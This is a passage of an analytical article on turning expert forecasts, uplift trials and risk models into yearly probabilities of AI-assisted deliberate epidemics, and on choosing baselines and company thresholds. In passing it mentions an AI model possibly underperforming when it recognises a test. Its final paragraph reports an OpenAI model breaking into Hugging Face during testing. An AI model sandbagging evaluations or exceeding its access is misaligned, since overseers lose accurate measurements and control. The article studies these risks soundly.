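| Saeri and colleagues | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from AI used in weapons or cyberattacks | 21.0% in five years | 4.6% |
| Institute's 2026 panel, experts | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 0.08% or 1% by 2030 | 0.02% or 0.2% |

The 4.6% and the 0.3% don't contradict each other, because they describe different events. The 21% doesn't show how much of it the experts assigned to biology. The answer format may also have pushed the number up. Participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and someone filling in five boxes might put five points in the last one without believing the chance is 1 in 20. All 24 risks came out at 5% or more, even with efforts to reduce them, which could be due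 to the format or to the panel being very worried.

### Why tiny probabilities are hard to trust

People who forecast epidemics get almost no feedback, unlike weather forecasters, who learn from their mistakes because they find out every day whether it rained. If someone made 1,000 separate forecasts of 0.3%, about three of the events should happen if the forecasts were right, and about fifteen if the true risk were 1.5%. A thousand results would be enough to tell the difference, but nobody has close to that many for events of this kind.

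The forecasts for 2028 can be checked at the start of 2029, but the result will probably help little in judging which were better. A forecast of 0.3% implies a 99.7% chance that no human-caused epidemic will have killed 100,000 people, and a forecast of 1.5% implies a 98.5% chance. If there has been no such epidemic, that outcome was only 1.01 times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher one.

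Medians also hide how much people disagree. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold gap between the quartiles. A median of 0.3% could come from one group near 0.01% and another near 1%, with hardly anyone believing 0.3%. A change in the median can mislead too, as in this invented example:

| Expert | Forecast | Forecast if AI passes the test | Increase |
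|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 2% | 20 times |
| B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.3 times |
| C | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5 times |
| Median of each column | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.5 times |

The median forecast rises fivefold, although no expert thinks the risk would rise fivefold and two of the three think it would hardly change. TIME's summary that the "average" expert predicted a fivefold jump would be wrong here.

Averages have a different weakness, which affects the figures from Saeri and colleagues. If nine people say 0.1% and one says 20%, the median stays at 0.1%, but the one high answer raises the average from 0.1% to about 2.1%.

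The results also depend on who takes part. The tournament recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on threats to human survival, and Williams agreed with a reader that they were probably more worried than biosecurity specialists in general. Only seven of the 14 experts completed the final survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may also be unusually worried, and their experts rated only the risks they specialised in, which may be the ones that worry them most. The 2025 survey had a broader mix of biologists, but one way to be included was to have attended workshops on AI and biosecurity.

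Surveys and risk models are not fully independent evidence either. Righetti had the institute's help with a forecasting survey while working on a model of AI and bioterrorism, so agreement between that model and the institute's results would be weaker evidence than it seems.

### What forecasting records can add

Some of the forecasts in these surveys can already be checked. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. The group's median forecast was also clearly more accurate than a typical member's, which is a good reason to use medians even though they hide some information.

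Superforecasters and experts have both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as soon as it did, in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. But forecasters overestimated progress in green technology, expecting hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so simply raising all their forecasts of technological progress would not correct them.

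Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The same rule would have correctly predicted no deliberate epidemic every year since the Second World War, but it would miss the first one to occur. A good score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that someone can judge the probability of a rare disaster.

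Accurate forecasters do not seem to agree with each other about the larger risks. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory trial put the risk of an epidemic lower than the whole group did, at 0.18% before they learned the result and 0.10% after. But the tournament, which had many more participants, found almost no connection between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. Fifteen people are too few to outweigh that finding, and predicting how novices handle laboratory work is a different skill from predicting whether anyone will start an epidemic.

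Two panels put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, and both thought it would rise to about 1.3% if AI gave half of beginners real laboratory skills. The forecasts are decent evidence of what informed people believe and which developments would worry them, but much weaker evidence that the true risk is 0.3% rather than 0.05% or 1%, since many of the forecasters would themselves have chosen one of those numbers.

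## How are tests of AI models turned into a yearly probability?

Researchers can measure how much AI helps people with biology and combine the result with estimates of how many people might attempt an attack. This takes many more assumptions than asking forecasters for a probability, but the assumptions are written down, so critics can dispute them one at a time.

### What an uplift trial measures

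An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. The organisers usually assign participants at random to either a group with the internet and an AI model or a control group with only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a clear difference in results is probably due to the AI.

Researchers often call the control group's result the "baseline", which is easily confused with a baseline risk per year. Suppose 5% of the control group complete a task and 10% of the AI group do. AI has doubled the success rate among people who try, but the trial doesn't measure how many people would attempt an attack. If there is one serious attempt every ten years, the doubling raises the rate of successful attacks from 0.5% to 1% a year, but if there is one every thousand years, the rate rises from 0.005% to 0.01% a year.

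The early trials tested written plans. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, compared attack plans written with and without AI. It found no statistically significant difference in viability, but AI models then were much weaker than today's.

Anthropic's 2025 acquisition trial, which also tested planning, found that participants with AI scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. Anterola and colleagues report smaller ratios from Anthropic's trials of written laboratory protocols. Participants scored 1.82 times as high as the control group with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. These trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the differences between models could be due to chance. An AI model might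 also perform worse if it recognises that it is being tested.

An increase in test scores does not necessarily mean a proportional increase in success rates. If AI cuts the number of fatal mistakes in a plan from ten to five, the score may double, but the plan still fails.

The gains can be larger when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on most of the tests that had expert scores. But the AI models did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

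### Novices in a real laboratory

OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. To test whether such knowledge helps beginners with physical work, the research group Active Site ran the 153-novice trial whose results forecasters had tried to predict.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus. The study ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-seven participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters switched off, and 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed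 the work didn't know which group it came from.

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Because the tasks proved much harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

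Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (0.74 to 2.62). For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. AI is therefore likely to give novices a modest benefit, but this evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers chose the combined analysis after the trial.

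Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and chat records and found a higher success rate for the hands-on part of the trial than the original analysis had implied. That analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as making the right choices in a planning step done entirely on a computer, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded at the laboratory task that followed. Some readers took the trial as proof that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used choices that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part was 12 of 29, or 41%.

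The AI models had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial could well find more uplift. But the 41% may be too high for novices in general, because people who planned correctly were probably more capable already.

AI companies summarise their own tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. In April 2026 OpenAI called the biological uplift from GPT-5.5 "modest". Anthropic reported that none of the plans people wrote with Claude Mythos Preview was both much improved by AI and likely to succeed. Anthropic also judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model than its Mythos 5, gives "limited" uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop biological weapons. Converting these judgements into a yearly probability requires a risk model.

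### From a success rate to a risk

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI set out a general method in December 2025. It starts from a simple equation:

risk = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Their method has six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, defined by who attacks, whom they attack and how, and break each scenario into factors they can estimate. They estimate those factors for attackers who use little or no AI. Then they pick indicators of what AI can do, such as test scores, and ask experts how a given score would change each factor. Finally, they combine the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from the range that experts consider plausible and multiplies the values together. The spread of results shows how uncertain the answer is.

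Murray and colleagues have mostly applied the method to cyberattacks. Because few people know both AI and the relevant field, they also tried replacing some experts with AI models, after checking the models' answers against human ones. This is cheaper, but AI models learn from what people have written and may repeat people's mistakes.

### Six factors for one kind of attack

Righetti's 2025 model, written for the research organisation GovAI, applies similar reasoning to biology. It covers people who act alone or in very small groups, make a known virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It leaves out states, larger groups and accidents, so it can't give the total risk of a human-caused epidemic. The equation has six factors:

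expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × escalation × deaths

Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. These are the baseline values, with Righetti's own grades for the evidence:

| Factor | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others | Evidence |
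|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | High |
| Laboratory success: could make the virus in a working laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | Low |
| Operational success: could also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory | 65% | 26% | 26% | Medium |
| Intent: would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million | Low |
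| Escalation: a release kills more than 10,000 people | 20% | 20% | 20% | Low |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | High |

The summary tables describe operational success as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", which is the opposite. This must be a mistake, because the detailed calculation uses the number as a success rate. Of the 33,000 PhDs who could succeed in the laboratory, the calculation keeps 65%, or about 22,000. If the label were right, PhDs would also be the group most likely to fail at this stage, but Righetti argues that they would find it easier than others would.

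### Redoing the arithmetic

After the first three factors, Righetti has 22,000 PhDs, 100,000 STEM graduates and 49,000 others who could carry out an attack. Multiplying each number by the group's intent gives the attacks per year:

- PhDs: 22,000 × 0.3 per million = 0.66%
- STEM graduates: 100,000 × 0.03 per million = 0.30%
- Others: 49,000 × 0.01 per million = 0.05%

The total chance of a release is about 1% a year. One release in five escalates into an epidemic, so the chance of an epidemic is about 0.2% a year, or one every 500 years. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is 5,000 expected deaths a year.

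Righetti's published results are lower, at 0.15% a year (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) and 2,000 deaths. They come from a Monte Carlo simulation in which every factor has a wide range. The death toll, for example, runs from 100,000 to 10 million. If the tolls follow a log-normal distribution, the default in the version of the model that Righetti gave to reviewers, their median is 1 million, which is ten times the bottom of the range and a tenth of the top. The largest epidemics raise the average to about 2.7 million, close to the 2.5 million in the table.

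The published results behave like medians. A 0.15% chance of 1 million deaths gives 1,500 deaths a year, which is close to 2,000. The numbers of capable people in each group behave more like averages, which is why they add up to 171,000 while Righetti's overall figure is 89,000. The hand calculation gives a higher result because it mixes averages with medians.

This matters because "expected deaths" normally means the average. If every factor is log-normal with the range Righetti gives, the average chance of an epidemic is about 0.6% a year and the average toll is about 16,000 deaths a year, eight times the published figure. Much of that average comes from simulations in which several factors are high at once, so someone who thinks the ranges are too wide would estimate a lower average. But a government deciding how much to spend on preventing such attacks would usually want the average,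 since the worst cases barely affect the median.

### What the main AI scenario adds

In the main AI scenario, future AI has passed two tests. In a randomised trial, it enables an extra 10% of STEM graduates to make a virus of a specified difficulty within three months. It also helps graduates write attack plans that expert judges score at 7 out of 9 on average, compared with 3.5 for teams with only the internet in RAND's study.

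The number of capable people then rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, to about 1.0% a year (90% interval 0.15% to 13%), because most of the newly capable people are in groups with low intent. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion, using a US government figure of roughly $8.75 million per life.

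Righetti changes more inputs than the tests would measure. The chance of laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% for STEM graduates, but also from 20% to 40% for PhDs and from 0.1% to 1% for others. Intent doubles for STEM graduates and others, because Righetti reasons that people are more willing to try something that is likely to work.

Multiplying the values in the summary table directly shows how much each change adds:

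| Assumptions | Attacks per year by PhDs | By STEM graduates | By others | Epidemics per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.59% | 0.16% | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| AI improves laboratory success only | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Intent also doubles in two groups | 1.2% | 3.4% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

Nearly half of the added risk comes from doubling intent. Only about a third comes from STEM graduates' improved success in the laboratory, which is the only change in the table that the hypothetical trial would measure directly. People may become more willing to try as their chances improve, but no uplift trial tests that. If an AI model passed the laboratory test, that would be strong evidence for the 11% but much weaker evidence for a risk of 1% a year.

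Righetti keeps operational success the same because he assumes that the newly capable people would be less able on average, which roughly cancels out AI's help with planning. In a further scenario, AI also helps identify more dangerous viruses. The probability rises only a little, to 1.3% a year, but expected deaths reach 52,000, mostly because the assumed death toll of an epidemic rises from 2.5 million to 10 million.

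### Which factors rest on data

The number of people is the best-supported input. For PhDs, Righetti starts with about 2,600 relevant US doctorates a year and multiplies by 16 years of graduates, by 0.6 to count only those with enough money, and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. This gives about 87,000, which Righetti rounds to 100,000 and then raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates. Even if this estimate is off by a factor of two, other inputs are far more uncertain.

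Experts disagree about the chance of laboratory success, which makes it much harder to estimate. In an earlier exercise, 12 experts put it at 55% to 75% for highly skilled people and 0% to 5% for novices. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey implies about 11% for PhDs and 1% for STEM graduates. These figures are low partly because they allow for people giving up. Righetti assumes that of those who work on an attack for a month, only 32% continue for three months and 8% for a year. Most of the STEM graduates who succeed today would be among the few who persist, so AI would have to help people succeed much faster to change the total substantially.

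Estimates of how often people try to obtain biological weapons rest largely on judgement. Past cases suggest about 0.01 attempts per million STEM graduates a year. The rate would be ten times higher if such attempts were as common as attempts to assassinate US presidents. Righetti's estimate of 0.03 lies between these two figures. Official records may miss most attempts. For one poison, public incidents in the United States imply about 0.3 cases a year, but some experts told Righetti that the true number was above ten.

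The escalation factor comes from three rough guesses. Righetti gives a 40% chance that known viruses include one that could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which Righetti rounds to 20%. Experts in the survey split into two groups on whether such a virus exists, so few of them would have chosen a number in the middle.

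The evidence on deaths gets a high grade because natural pandemics are well studied, but no deliberate epidemic has occurred to show whether natural pandemics are a good guide to deliberate ones. An attacker might choose a virus that is easy to make over one that is deadly, or avoid the mildest ones.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% a year for the baseline, with 2,000 expected deaths, and 0.6% for the main AI scenario, with 8,000. This is only partly reassuring, because they had read Righetti's draft first and may have stayed close to its numbers. Individual answers also varied widely, and some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same factor didn't overlap.

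### Are the factors independent?

Multiplying average success rates works only if success at one stage makes success at the next no more likely, which is rarely true because people who are good at one difficult task tend to be good at others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 people out of 100 have a 90% chance of passing each of two stages, and the other 90 have a 1% chance. The average success rate is 9.9% at each stage. Multiplying the averages gives about 1% of people passing both stages, but about 8% would pass both, nearly all of them from the skilled group.

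The solution is to estimate the success rate at each stage only among people who have passed the earlier ones. In the example, 82% of those who pass the first stage also pass the second, and 9.9% × 82% gives the correct 8%. Anterola and colleagues point out that multiplying rates defined this way is exact. However, these rates are hard to estimate, because experts may answer for a typical person and forget that only unusually capable people reach the later stages.

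Righetti saw this problem and describes raising the chance of operational success from about 20% for novices in general to 50% for those who had already succeeded in the laboratory. But the tables use 26% or 33% for STEM graduates and others. Multiplying the summary values with 50% instead gives a baseline of 0.2% a year and an AI scenario of about 2%, nearly twice the published result.

Intent and skill may be linked too. Someone who expects to fail is less likely to start, and a biologist may be more aware that such an attack is possible. Righetti allows for this by assuming that PhDs are ten times as likely to intend an attack as STEM graduates, but does not account for differences within each group. If the people most willing to try are the most capable in their group, the model underestimates the risk. It overestimates the risk if they are mostly less capable than others in their group,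 and research on lone attackers finds that many are incompetent.

Alternative routes can also raise the chance of success. If an attacker has two independent ways to get through a stage and each works 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Anterola and colleagues warn that a model with only one route per stage will underestimate the chance of success when such alternatives exist.

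The same multiplication limits what AI can add at stages that are already easy. Suppose a stage that depends on information has an 80% success rate and one that depends on physical work has a 2% rate. Perfect information would raise the overall chance of success only from 1.6% to 2%, while doubling the physical stage's rate to 4% would raise the overall chance to 3.2%. This is a good reason to be cautious about scores on written tests, though Anterola and colleagues expect laboratory automation to make the physical stages easier over time.

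### Can a trial result go straight into the model?

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the closest match to Righetti's laboratory test, and Righetti was one of its senior authors. A rough 95% interval for the difference between its two groups is from 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. The AI models of mid-2025 therefore probably fell short of the 10-point threshold, at least with these participants and tasks.

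Using the combined estimate in the risk model raises the yearly probability of an epidemic only slightly. If AI makes STEM graduates and others 1.32 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, and nothing else changes, the probability rises from 0.16% to 0.17%. At the estimate's upper limit of 2.35 times, the probability rises to 0.21%. The effect is small because the trial included only novices, so the increase is not applied to PhDs, who account for about three-quarters of the model's baseline risk.

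This estimate could easily be too low. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI and could work on the tasks only during sessions, and 40% of the AI group never showed the AI an image. A determined person could take much longer and use a newer model. People who volunteer for a paid study may also be less persistent than the few who would spend a year on an attack.

Other differences make the real task harder than the trial. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks and let participants practise each skill separately. Participants also didn't have to hide their work. The safety filters were off, so people using a well-protected public model would probably get less help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

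These differences don't cancel out in any known way. A larger trial would narrow the statistical interval but still not measure intent, escalation or how people behave when they risk arrest.

### Checking the answer against the world

Cyber risk is easier to check than biological risk because cyberattacks are common. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Researchers can also test whether an AI model can complete an entire attack on a simulated company network. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues argue that no comparable evidence exists for biology. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has observed how often they occur, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. They describe the numbers in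 a biological model as "structured expert priors", meaning organised expert opinions that cannot be checked against a record of attacks.

Estimates can be imprecise even when events are frequent. For example, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage that runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The advantage of cyber data is that people will eventually be able to identify a bad forecast by comparing it with actual losses.

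Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covers every stage of an attack, that several companies accept and on which AI models don't already score near the maximum, so they only sketched a future threshold. It might apply, for example, when the 90th percentile of the estimated uplift exceeds 2 and the uplift comes at the stages that currently hold attackers back. Such a rule is cautious because greater uncertainty makes it easier to trigger. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in its main result, yet the 90th percentiles of their combined estimates are close to the limit, at roughly 1.9 for the core tasks and 2.1 for a typical task.

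The number of attempts implied by Righetti's model can be compared with the historical record. If people without the necessary skill are as likely to try as those with it, multiplying the number of people in each group by the model's figure for intent gives 0.05 attempts a year by PhDs, 0.6 by STEM graduates and 2 by others. That would be between two and three attempts a year worldwide, nearly all of them failures. Righetti's report counts 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and elsewhere counts 48 attempts by individuals. Even 48 over that period is only 1.5 a year, and most of those people were probably not trying to start an epidemic. Either many attempts never become public, or people who lack the skill rarely start, or the intent figures are too high. Police and intelligence agencies could help settle this by publishing yearly totals of the attempts they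 know about, without case details.

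## Which baseline should the risk from AI be compared with?

Even people who agree on how much risk AI adds may disagree about whether it is a lot, because they are comparing it with different things. Four baselines are common, and each suits a different question:

| Baseline | Question it answers | Rate per year in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded epidemic events | How much busier would health agencies be? | about 200 events |
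| Natural epidemics | How does the risk from AI compare with the risk from nature? | 3% |
| Human-caused epidemics without AI | How much does AI change the risk from accidents and attacks? | 0.3% |
| The world with existing AI models | What would one more model change? | depends on those models |

The 3% and 0.3% are both for epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The 3% is illustrative, and a little below the rate of accepted pandemics since 1900. The experts' median forecast was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI passed a hard virology test. For simplicity, the examples treat the whole increase from 0.3% to 1.5% as risk added by AI.

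### One severe epidemic among 200 events

Comparing AI risk with all recorded epidemic events makes almost any risk look tiny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 events in a year kill an average of 500 people each, and that one more epidemic then kills a million. The number of events rises by 0.5%, but deaths rise elevenfold, from 100,000 to 1.1 million.

The forecast increase from 0.3% to 1.5% would add an average of 0.012 epidemics a year, or 0.006% of a yearly count of 200. That is too small to detect in WHO's yearly totals, which have ranged from 115 to 358.

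The number of events is still a reasonable measure of health agencies' workload. If AI led to many more hoaxes or small incidents, the agencies would have to investigate them all.

### Adding the natural and human-caused rates

Natural and human-caused epidemics mostly have separate causes, so their rates can be added. Without more capable AI, the combined rate is 3% + 0.3% = 3.3% a year. With it, the rate is 3% + 1.5% = 4.5% a year. This increase of 1.2 percentage points, or about one extra epidemic every 83 years, is a fivefold rise in the human-caused rate and a 36% rise in the combined rate.

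The 36% depends heavily on the natural rate, which is very uncertain:

| Natural rate | Combined rate before | Combined rate after | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 92% |
| 3% | 3.3% | 4.5% | 36% |
| 6% | 6.3% | 7.5% | 19% |

The increase is 1.2 percentage points in every row, which makes it the safer number to quote. Analysts can estimate a combined rate from past epidemics without deciding how COVID-19 began, because the pandemic counts once either way.

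### Comparing expected deaths

A comparison of rates treats an epidemic that kills 100,001 people the same as one that kills 50 million. Comparing expected deaths avoids this, but the result then depends on how deadly each kind of epidemic is. This table uses invented averages:

| Average deaths per epidemic | Natural, deaths per year | Human-caused at 0.3% | Human-caused at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
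| 1 million for both | 30,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 million natural, 5 million human-caused | 30,000 | 15,000 | 75,000 |
| 5 million natural, 1 million human-caused | 150,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 |

At 1.5% a year, human-caused epidemics are half as frequent as natural ones, so they cause more expected deaths if the average one kills more than twice as many people as the average natural one. At 0.3%, it would have to kill more than ten times as many.

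Depending on which published estimates are used, the risk added by AI could be smaller or larger than the natural risk. The main AI scenario in Righetti's GovAI model adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which is 5% of the natural total estimated by Glennerster and colleagues (240,000) and about 0.5% of the total estimated by Madhav and colleagues (2.5 million). In the scenario where AI also helps identify more dangerous viruses, the top of Righetti's 90% range is 984,000 deaths a year, which would be about four times the lower natural estimate and about 40% of the higher one.

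These comparisons probably make the risk from AI look too small. Righetti's model covers only individuals and very small groups. Its central results also behave like medians, whereas the estimates of natural risk are averages.

### Should natural risk set the standard?

Some people argue that AI risk should be compared with natural risk to show its relative size. Murray and colleagues list comparison with better-studied risks as a benefit of numerical models. The argument is strongest for decisions about public spending, because a death from a natural epidemic is as bad as a death from an attack, and hospitals, vaccine factories and disease surveillance help against both. In the example, removing all the human-caused risk would still leave a risk of 3% a year, two-thirds of the total.

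But the larger risk isn't always the better one to spend money on. Suppose a billion dollars could cut either the natural rate by 2% of its value or the human-caused rate by 20%. The first option would remove 0.06 percentage points and the second 0.3, so spending on the smaller risk would prevent five times as many epidemics.

Others reply that a risk somebody chooses to create needs its own limit, however dangerous nature is. Murray and colleagues cite an example from the US aviation regulator, which requires that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. That is about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Aircraft makers must meet this limit even though heart disease kills more people.

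Using nature as the standard could also let the total risk from AI grow large. If each AI company were allowed to add up to a tenth of the natural rate, or 0.3 percentage points a year, ten companies could together add 3 percentage points, which equals the natural rate.

A fixed limit has drawbacks too. A limit based only on harm could block a model that would prevent more deaths than it caused. Compliance would also be much harder to check than with the aviation rule, because aircraft fly millions of hours and component failures are recorded, whereas there are no known large deliberate epidemics to count.

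Supporters of a separate limit add that deliberate epidemics may be worse than natural ones. An attacker can choose what to release and try again after a failure. A government might also blame another country for an attack and retaliate, and estimates based on natural pandemics don't include deaths from such a war. Nobody knows whether deliberate epidemics would be worse on average, or by how much.

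The two positions are easier to reconcile if they apply to different decisions. Total risk is a sensible guide to how much a government should spend on preparing for epidemics, but a poor guide to whether a company should release a model, because a high natural rate of epidemics doesn't make an avoidable one more acceptable.

### Could AI also lower the risk?

AI may help scientists develop vaccines faster or detect outbreaks earlier, which would reduce natural risk. If the human-caused rate rose to 1.5%, AI would have to cut the natural rate from 3% to 1.8% to keep the combined rate at 3.3%. That would mean preventing two out of every five large natural epidemics, which would be difficult.

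Vaccines and early detection can also make epidemics smaller, which makes the target easier to reach. If every epidemic kills a million people on average, the added risk raises expected deaths from 33,000 to 45,000 a year. Cutting the death toll of every epidemic by 27% would bring the total back to 33,000. If human-caused epidemics instead kill 5 million on average, the cut would have to be 57%.

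OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes Rosalind Biodefense, a programme announced in May 2026 that helps trusted developers build tools for biodefence and pandemic preparedness. OpenAI wants AI to strengthen preparedness faster than it increases risk. Showing whether the company is meeting this goal would require measuring both effects.

Better defences might also discourage attacks. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Guerra (2026) calls for several layers of defence and suggests that a fast response to outbreaks may deter attackers. If so, vaccines and surveillance would lower the rate of human-caused outbreaks as well as the death toll. A fast response would probably do little to deter someone who wanted to cause panic more than deaths.

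Estimates for cybercrime give a rough idea of how much ignoring AI's help to defenders can change a risk estimate. Anterola and colleagues estimated that AI could add about $68 billion of harm a year from cyberattacks, assuming it gives defenders no help. Most of that harm comes from common attacks such as phishing. If AI helped defenders prevent half the harm from common attacks, the total would fall to about $43 billion, and if it helped them prevent three-quarters, to about $31 billion. Anterola and colleagues have no equivalent figures for biology.

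Only benefits that depend on releasing a model to everyone should count in favour of doing so. If a vaccine laboratory can use the model through a restricted programme, for example, a public release adds risk without adding that defensive benefit.

### A baseline that moves with each new model

Comparing each new model only with existing ones can hide a large total increase. Suppose the risk starts at 0.3% a year and each new model raises it by a tenth. No single release looks alarming, but after 17 of them the risk is 1.5% a year. If four companies each released three models a year, the risk would reach that level in less than a year and a half.

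In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), for example, SecureBio compared the model with earlier ones and found "mixed changes" in biological ability, with no sudden jump. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't show how much AI has changed since, say, 2021.

Comparing new models with existing ones still makes sense, because withholding a new model protects hardly anybody if an equally capable one is already free to download. Comparing successive models can also reveal faults. SecureBio noticed that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested without its outer safety filters, rarely refused one type of dangerous request that earlier models had refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request in the test.

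The comparison is much less reliable when several companies use it at once. Suppose two companies release equally capable models that together raise the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would not reduce the risk, because attackers would use the other one. Each model would then be counted as adding no risk, even though the two together add 1.2 percentage points.

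A fixed reference date solves this problem because every company measures from the same starting point. But researchers can't recruit a control group from 2021, and today's participants may already have learned from AI. If laboratory services have become cheaper since 2021, researchers who compare with that year would also attribute some of the effect to AI. They can avoid some of these problems by giving a present-day control group every current tool except AI.

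A fixed threshold also becomes less informative after a model has crossed it. Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to give significant help with known biological or chemical weapons to people with basic technical training. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the company's assessment of that model therefore focused on the next threshold, which concerns expert work. Further increases in the help AI gives beginners could then get less attention, even though that help might matter a great deal to the total risk.

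Using both comparisons avoids most of these problems. The fixed date captures the total increase, while the latest model shows what has just changed.

### What the AI companies' rules require

Murray and colleagues point out that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what models can do, not for risk. A company can therefore apply its framework without estimating how likely an epidemic is.

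OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses 2021 as a fixed reference date. A model has "High" biological capability if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing such a model. The higher level, "Critical", covers help with highly dangerous new threats. OpenAI must stop developing a model at that level until the company has worked out adequate safeguards.

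OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say how likely such harm has to be. Righetti concludes that his main AI scenario meets the definition because he values the expected deaths it adds at about $100 billion a year. This compares a yearly average with a definition that seems to describe an actual outcome. If so, any epidemic in his model would qualify, since each kills more than 10,000 people, and the lack of a probability threshold would matter even more.

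The framework also allows the baseline to change. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards. It must announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge that the overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully. These conditions should slow a cycle of companies weakening safeguards in response to one another, but they may not stop it, because each further reduction could look small next to the risk the competitor has already added.

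OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical levels (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The immediate causes involved hacking, not biology. One OpenAI model may have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and another had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

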